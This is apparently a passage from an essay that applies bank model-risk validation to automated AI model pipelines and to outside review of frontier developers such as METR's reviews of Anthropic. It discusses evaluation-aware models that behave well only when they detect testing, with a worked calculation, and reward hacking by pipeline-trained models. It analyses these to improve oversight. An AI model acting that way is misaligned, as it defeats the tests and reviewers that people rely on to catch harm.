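Having the same AI model write and review code also worked fairly well in *Broken by Default* (2026). The AI models recognized security flaws in 70 of 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable. They missed the flaws in the other 19 even though they were told to look for them, whereas a validator seldom knows in advance what kind of fault a bank's model has.

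A large panel of AI reviewers adds less than its size suggests. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates the number of independent votes that *n* reviewers are worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. It measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) got a similar result for nine judges, all of which were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Using another kind of AI may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge erred in much the same places.

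None of these experiments tested AI agents on real bank validations. They still suggest that a bank gains more from checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment, such as a back-test. Two language models may both misclassify a blank history as a clean one, but a back-test can reveal the error by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones.

### Whether automation frees people for judgment

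The best argument for automation is that it frees validators for work that software does badly. If software did 150 of the 400 hours of work on the scorecard, the validator could spend that time with the staff who maintain the payment file and the loan officers who use the score. A ten-minute conversation might have revealed what the zeros meant.

The bank may prefer to save the money, though. With AI work growing and resources flat, it may also spend the saved hours on other models instead of deeper reviews. Deloitte's figures don't suggest that much of the time has gone into better validation, since almost half of the banks saw no effect on accuracy. But the figures are based on the opinions of the people who run the departments, and few banks can measure how many faults their validators miss.

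Automation can also weaken validators' judgment, even though it is meant to give them more time to use it. If an agent drafts a report that doesn't mention the false zeros, the validator has to notice the omission. Validators could list their concerns about the model before reading the draft, but that uses some of the time saved.

Banks rely heavily on such human checks. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 71% of institutions used human review to control AI, while 10% tested how often their systems made things up. Yet only one in five banks uses tools to monitor whether human review of generative AI works, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Four of the six global systemically important banks that answered track figures such as the numbers of escalations and detected errors.

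The validation agent may also go unreviewed. In ProSight's survey, 59% of institutions kept a separate inventory for AI systems, and 42% of respondents said they never validate the systems in such an inventory. At one of those banks, an agent could help validate hundreds of models even though no one independent had tested the agent.

Effective challenge requires standing in the bank, which even an excellent agent lacks. If the agent finds the false zeros on Friday, a person still has to persuade the head of lending not to launch on Monday. That person has to answer questions about the data and defend the finding, which will be harder if they have only approved the agent's draft.

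## Applying the bank regime to automatically produced AI models

Suppose a company runs an automated pipeline, software that builds, tests and proposes new AI models with little human work on each. A department asks for a model that sorts complaints or checks invoices, and AI agents in the pipeline train several candidates, compare them and propose the best. If the pipeline proposes 1,000 models a week, a new one arrives about every ten minutes, day and night, whereas the scorecard's validator had 400 hours for one model.

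### Drexler's services and proposals for bank-style checks

The researcher K. Eric Drexler described something close to this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI development to become a set of automated services, each with a limited task such as preparing data, proposing designs, or training and testing the results. Many earlier writers had instead imagined advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself. In Drexler's account, the services together speed up AI research, including research on the services themselves, while people decide what to build and which results to use.

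This picture suits bank-style oversight because a process with separate steps gives people points at which to inspect or stop the work. Its weak point is human direction, since people who have no time to examine the models they choose among have only nominal control.

The part of Drexler's forecast about automation is already coming true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the AI developer Anthropic using extensive internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The finding gives less support to his forecast that narrow services would spread, because Anthropic's main products are a few large, general models.

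Several people have proposed borrowing risk management practices from banks. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett suggested how AI companies could apply the three lines, which he expected to close gaps in coverage and help boards supervise management. Di Francesco and colleagues applied the British model risk principles for banks to safety-critical engineering. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee worked through how bank model risk practices would apply to AI agents, from the inventory to the three lines. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but wrote in a personal capacity.

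Patrick Harker, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 (American Banker, *Patrick T. Harker*), argued in September that examiners already have some of the tools for AI. He was writing about AI inside banks, so his argument extends the regime to a new technology within the same industry. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended the comparison to AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that each leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, for which he cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

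### What carries over, and on what condition

Most parts of the bank regime have an obvious counterpart at the pipeline, but each depends on something the company would have to arrange:

| Part of the regime | At the pipeline | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The pipeline writes an entry for each model | No model can run without an entry |
| Stated use | Each model has a list of tasks and permissions | Software enforces the list |
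| Tiers | Models that can do more harm get a deeper review | Someone outside the pipeline sets the tier |
| Separate reviewers | People who don't run the pipeline test its models | Their pay doesn't depend on how many they approve |
| Power to refuse | Reviewers can block a release | A model without a decision stays out of use |
| Monitoring | The company compares outputs with results | Results arrive in time to act on them |

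The register could work better here than it does in banks. A bank depends on an analyst noticing that a spreadsheet is a model, while the pipeline can automatically block any model that has no entry. The same software can enforce the stated use, whereas the scorecard's restriction to salaried applicants worked only if somebody remembered it. For example, if the entry for a complaint-sorting model gives it no access to payments, the model can't send a refund, even if a department wants it to.

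Tiering needs more care. The OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on a system's autonomy and more independent validation. Limiting autonomy is useful here because cutting a model's permissions takes a few minutes, while validation takes days. But the department that wants the model describes its intended use, and has the same reasons as the head of lending to understate the consequences. If the pipeline assigns the tiers, operators who want fast releases have a reason to adjust the rules until few models require a long review.

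Reviewers' power to refuse a model depends on whether it can be used before they decide. Banks could run a model under a temporary exception before its validation was finished. With 1,000 proposals a week, almost every model would run under such an exception. The company therefore has to keep unreviewed models out of use or admit that it is releasing them based on automatic tests.

It could also make one senior person accountable for everything the pipeline releases. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. An accountable person has a reason to slow the pipeline down when it produces models faster than reviewers can check them, but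 being accountable does not give that person any more information about the 1,000 models.

### 52,000 models and 158,000 hours

The invented bank with 3,000 models needed 158,000 validation hours a year, the work of about 105 people. Suppose the company has the same staff and a review takes 40 hours, as for a Tier 3 bank model. The reviewers can examine

158,000 ÷ 40 = 3,950 models a year

The pipeline produces 52,000 models a year, and the reviewers reach 7.6% of them. They finish 76 reviews a week, so the queue grows by 924 models a week. Reviewing every model would take 2.08 million hours a year, or almost 1,400 reviewers. Dividing the existing hours equally would leave three hours for each model, which may only be enough to read the pipeline's own test report.

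If AI tools halved the time for each review, the reviewers would still reach only 15% of the models. If the pipeline then doubled its output, they would be back at 7.6%. The company can add computers to the pipeline much more quickly than it can train reviewers.

A better way to save time is to review only the models that someone wants to use. As Di Francesco and colleagues point out, even an unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development cost if nobody uses its output. If departments adopt one proposal in 20, that leaves 2,600 models a year. Reviewing them for 40 hours each takes 104,000 hours, which the staff can manage. The company could instead spend 400 hours on each of the 260 most consequential models, as much as on a bank's Tier 1 models, and 20 hours on each of the other 2,340, for 150,800 hours in total.

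This works only if the company counts every kind of use. The pipeline may use a model that no department has adopted to label training data for other models or to grade them. Its mistakes can then end up in hundreds of models that departments do use in their software.

Reviewers should also test the adopted models on fresh data, because the models with the best scores will usually do worse than the pipeline reported, as happens with a fraud model picked from many versions.

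If departments adopt more models than the reviewers can handle, the company has to cap releases, accept lighter reviews or stop reviewing some models individually. A cap protects the standard of review, but competitors may not have one, and departments waiting for reviews will press the company to remove it.

### Validating the pipeline and sampling its models

The company can also validate the pipeline itself, much as a bank can approve a weekly retraining procedure within limits. Reviewers would examine the data the pipeline uses, the changes it may make, the tests it runs and its rules for proposing a model.

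Reviewers should look hardest at what the pipeline rewards. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend reviewing the reward function, the score that an automated system learns to increase, as strictly as any other risk policy. They draw on AI safety research into reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend. If the pipeline rewards complaint-handling models for closing cases quickly, it will favor models that close cases without solving anything. All of these models would pass the pipeline's tests, but a reviewer could find the cause by reading one line of the reward function.

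Reviewers can test the pipeline's checks by planting faults. Suppose they add 100 corrupted data files to its requests, and the checks stop 92. If 5% of the 52,000 genuine annual requests have faults of the same kind, about 208 faulty models a year will get through (52,000 × 5% × 8%). This estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, and it excludes any kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

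Sampling covers some of what planted faults miss. Reviewers fully examine a random sample of the models the pipeline produces. If they find no serious defect in 299 models, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below about 1%, using the zero-failure formula applied in trials of AI agents. The reviews take 11,960 hours, under 8% of the staff's time. This is a strong result for so little work, but a 1% defect rate among 52,000 models a year would still mean 520 with serious defects.

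A tighter bound soon becomes unaffordable:

| Upper bound on the defect rate | Models to review, with none defective | Hours | Defective models the bound still allows in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 11,960 | 520 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 119,800 | 52 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 1.2 million | 5 |

The bounds also assume that reviewers recognize every serious defect they meet. If they recognize only 60%, the bound in the first row rises from 520 defective models to more than 860. Whether even 520 is too many depends on what the models do. It may be fine if they sort internal emails, but would probably be far too many if they can move money.

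The result holds only for the pipeline that produced the sample. If its operators change it every month, 299 reviews spread over the year give about 25 for each version. With no defects among 25 models, the upper bound on the defect rate is 11%, which allows about 490 defective models a month. The company would have to limit how often the pipeline changes or spend much more on sampling. Drexler's services improve one another continually, so limiting changes would sacrifice some of the speed that makes them attractive.

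Clustered faults are a further problem. Suppose one bad file makes 50 of the year's models faulty, and all 50 schedule hospital appointments. They make up 0.1% of the output, so the company could truthfully report a defect rate below 1% while every scheduling model at those hospitals was faulty. A random sample of 299 has only about a 25% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewers can sample each important use separately, but they must then review 299 models for each use to establish the same 1% bound.

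The worst clusters come from something all the models share. Nagaraj and Lee analyze groups of AI agents built on one foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt for particular tasks. A fault in the foundation model can hit all of the agents at once, and adding more agents does not dilute the danger. With invented numbers, compare two pipelines that each average 156 failed models a year:

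| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 0.3% for each model | 1% a year that 30% of the models fail together |
| Typical year | Between about 120 and 190 failures | None |
| Worst year in 100 | About 190 failures | 15,600 failures |

If an outside event triggers the shared fault, such as a bad update to the foundation model, a sample from an ordinary year may show no sign of the fault, and the second pipeline would look better in 99 years out of 100.

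Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't replace prevention when the harm is irreversible, so companies would have to depend less on any one foundation model or remove dangerous abilities from agents. Part of this conclusion follows from their assumption that review can't intercept an irreversible action, and their numbers are illustrative. The assumption is realistic, though, for a payment that leaves within seconds. It also supports reviewing a model's permissions before release, because a model that can't make payments can't make a bad one.

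### Differences between AI models and scorecards

Unlike a scorecard, a general AI model has no single purpose for a validator to test it against. Drexler's narrow services are closer to the scorecard, and a company can keep them narrow by limiting each model's inputs and permissions. The bank regime therefore fits a pipeline of complaint sorters and invoice checkers fairly well. It is least suited to the large general models that leading AI developers build, which are also the models people worry about most.

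Outcomes are a harder problem, because a bank can see whether a loan defaults, but a company may never learn that a model has weakened the security of the software it writes. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra also considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, because AI companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an outsider could show to be true or false.

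Banks have a milder version of this problem with their models of severe recessions, which can be tested against few outcomes, so a lack of outcomes does not make the regime useless. But without outcomes, validation depends mostly on expert judgment about a model's design, which is the part of bank validation with the least evidence behind it.

The most serious difference is that a capable language model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a scorecard gives an applicant the same result whether a loan officer or a validator enters the data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended.

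Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of certain real situations, but detects that it is being tested in 95% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see harmful behavior in only 0.25% of their cases, so the chance that 299 tests find none is about 47%. If the model behaved the same way in tests as in use, that chance would be practically zero.

Bankers can reply that they have faced a similar problem. The traders and developers at JPMorgan behaved strategically even though the model did not, and banks with little capital tended to report low risk. The remedy was to use evidence that the people under review didn't control. An AI company can similarly test models on records of real work, or review a random sample of what they did for customers. Models have much more trouble recognizing a test drawn from real work. These checks catch small harms that recur, but would reveal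 a single irreversible act only after the harm was done. The objection is also stronger for more capable models, since a small model that only sorts complaints is unlikely to notice a test.

A bank can usually replace a failed model with loan officers or an earlier scorecard for a while. An AI company can often return to an earlier model too, but it has fewer fallbacks than a bank if its employees have lost the skill that the models replaced, or if every earlier version has the same fault.

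Banks also hold capital that absorbs losses from bad models, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent. That seems right for harm that money can't repair, but a company whose agent pays invoices could set money aside for wrong payments, much as a bank does for bad loans.

The existing method can also remain part of everyday work. Di Francesco and colleagues compared models with the practice they would replace, because existing practice has its own risks. In their weld example, an inspector's evaluation costs £350 per X-ray image. A mixed approach sends an image to the inspector only if the model predicts one of the two more serious kinds of damage. If cracks were the only defects, this approach would be the best choice when more than 87.2% of welds were sound. Below that threshold, defects are common enough that the model's misses cost more than the inspections it saves.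 A company could calculate a similar threshold for its complaint models, and using the mixed approach would keep some employees in practice.

### Outside challenge at AI developers

The leading AI developers already undergo a form of outside review. Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR published its response in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) broadly agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

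A bank validator might write something similar about a model for a portfolio with no defaults. The conclusion may well be right, but the tests would have given much the same results if it were wrong. This matters for future models because an argument based on limited abilities stops holding as those abilities grow.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from the models of mid-July. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also assessed the abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's models, before its release (METR (2026) gives the terms). The conditions varied a great deal:

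| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final text |
| Misalignment, October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
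| Automated research, November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

METR's incentives are better than a paid consultant's in one respect, because it was not paid for the Mythos evaluation. But it still depends on the developer for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms if it expects to need access again. Gyges objects that METR is too close to the people it reviews, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants. METR's criticism of the risk report is some evidence that it can still be frank, but it does not show what METR would do if frankness could stop a valuable product.

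METR specializes in this kind of evaluation, so its competence depends mostly on time, staff and information. Its reviewers described the October work as relatively lightweight, and Gyges considers METR too small for the job. Anthropic has since widened METR's access. Akinai (2026) reports for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that, from mid-October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic also cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

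In the November reviews, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in assessing AI-accelerated research. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers, which is a sensible reason. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and which findings depended on the redacted evidence. But other experts can't check METR's reasoning, and they would often disagree with it because the science is so young.

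METR's influence is hard to see from outside. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then said it expected Anthropic to update the public version. If the bank test is whether challenge gets models changed or stopped, a revised report is weak evidence of influence. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is too generous for now, because supervisors work inside a bank by law and can draw on legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission and can't block a release. METR is closer to a validator who has good access and can speak publicly but has no authority over the head of lending.

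Anthropic's report also contains a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of the risk assessment. The review may catch mistakes with little effort, but it has little value as independent challenge because Claude may share the faults under discussion and has no authority to insist on anything.

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes these as third-party audits of the safety practices for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

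Auditors are in a stronger position than METR because a developer can't cancel this review after an unpleasant one the year before. Their incentives will depend on who selects and pays them. If developers do, as companies usually do with financial auditors, a strict firm may lose clients to a lenient one. A larger doubt is whether the auditors will be competent. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, observes that the law requires a profession that does not exist. The few people who can judge evidence about misalignment mostly work at AI companies or in small groups like METR, so the auditors may either share METR's social ties or lack its knowledge.

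An audit of safety practices is also closer to the work of a bank's internal auditors, who don't retest models, than to the work of its validators. The invented company would produce 52,000 models between annual audits. The auditors could compare the register with the models actually running, repeat a few reviews and count the releases that reviewers had blocked. If there were none, and the company had adopted 2,600 models, the auditors would have good reason to doubt that anyone had the power to block a release.
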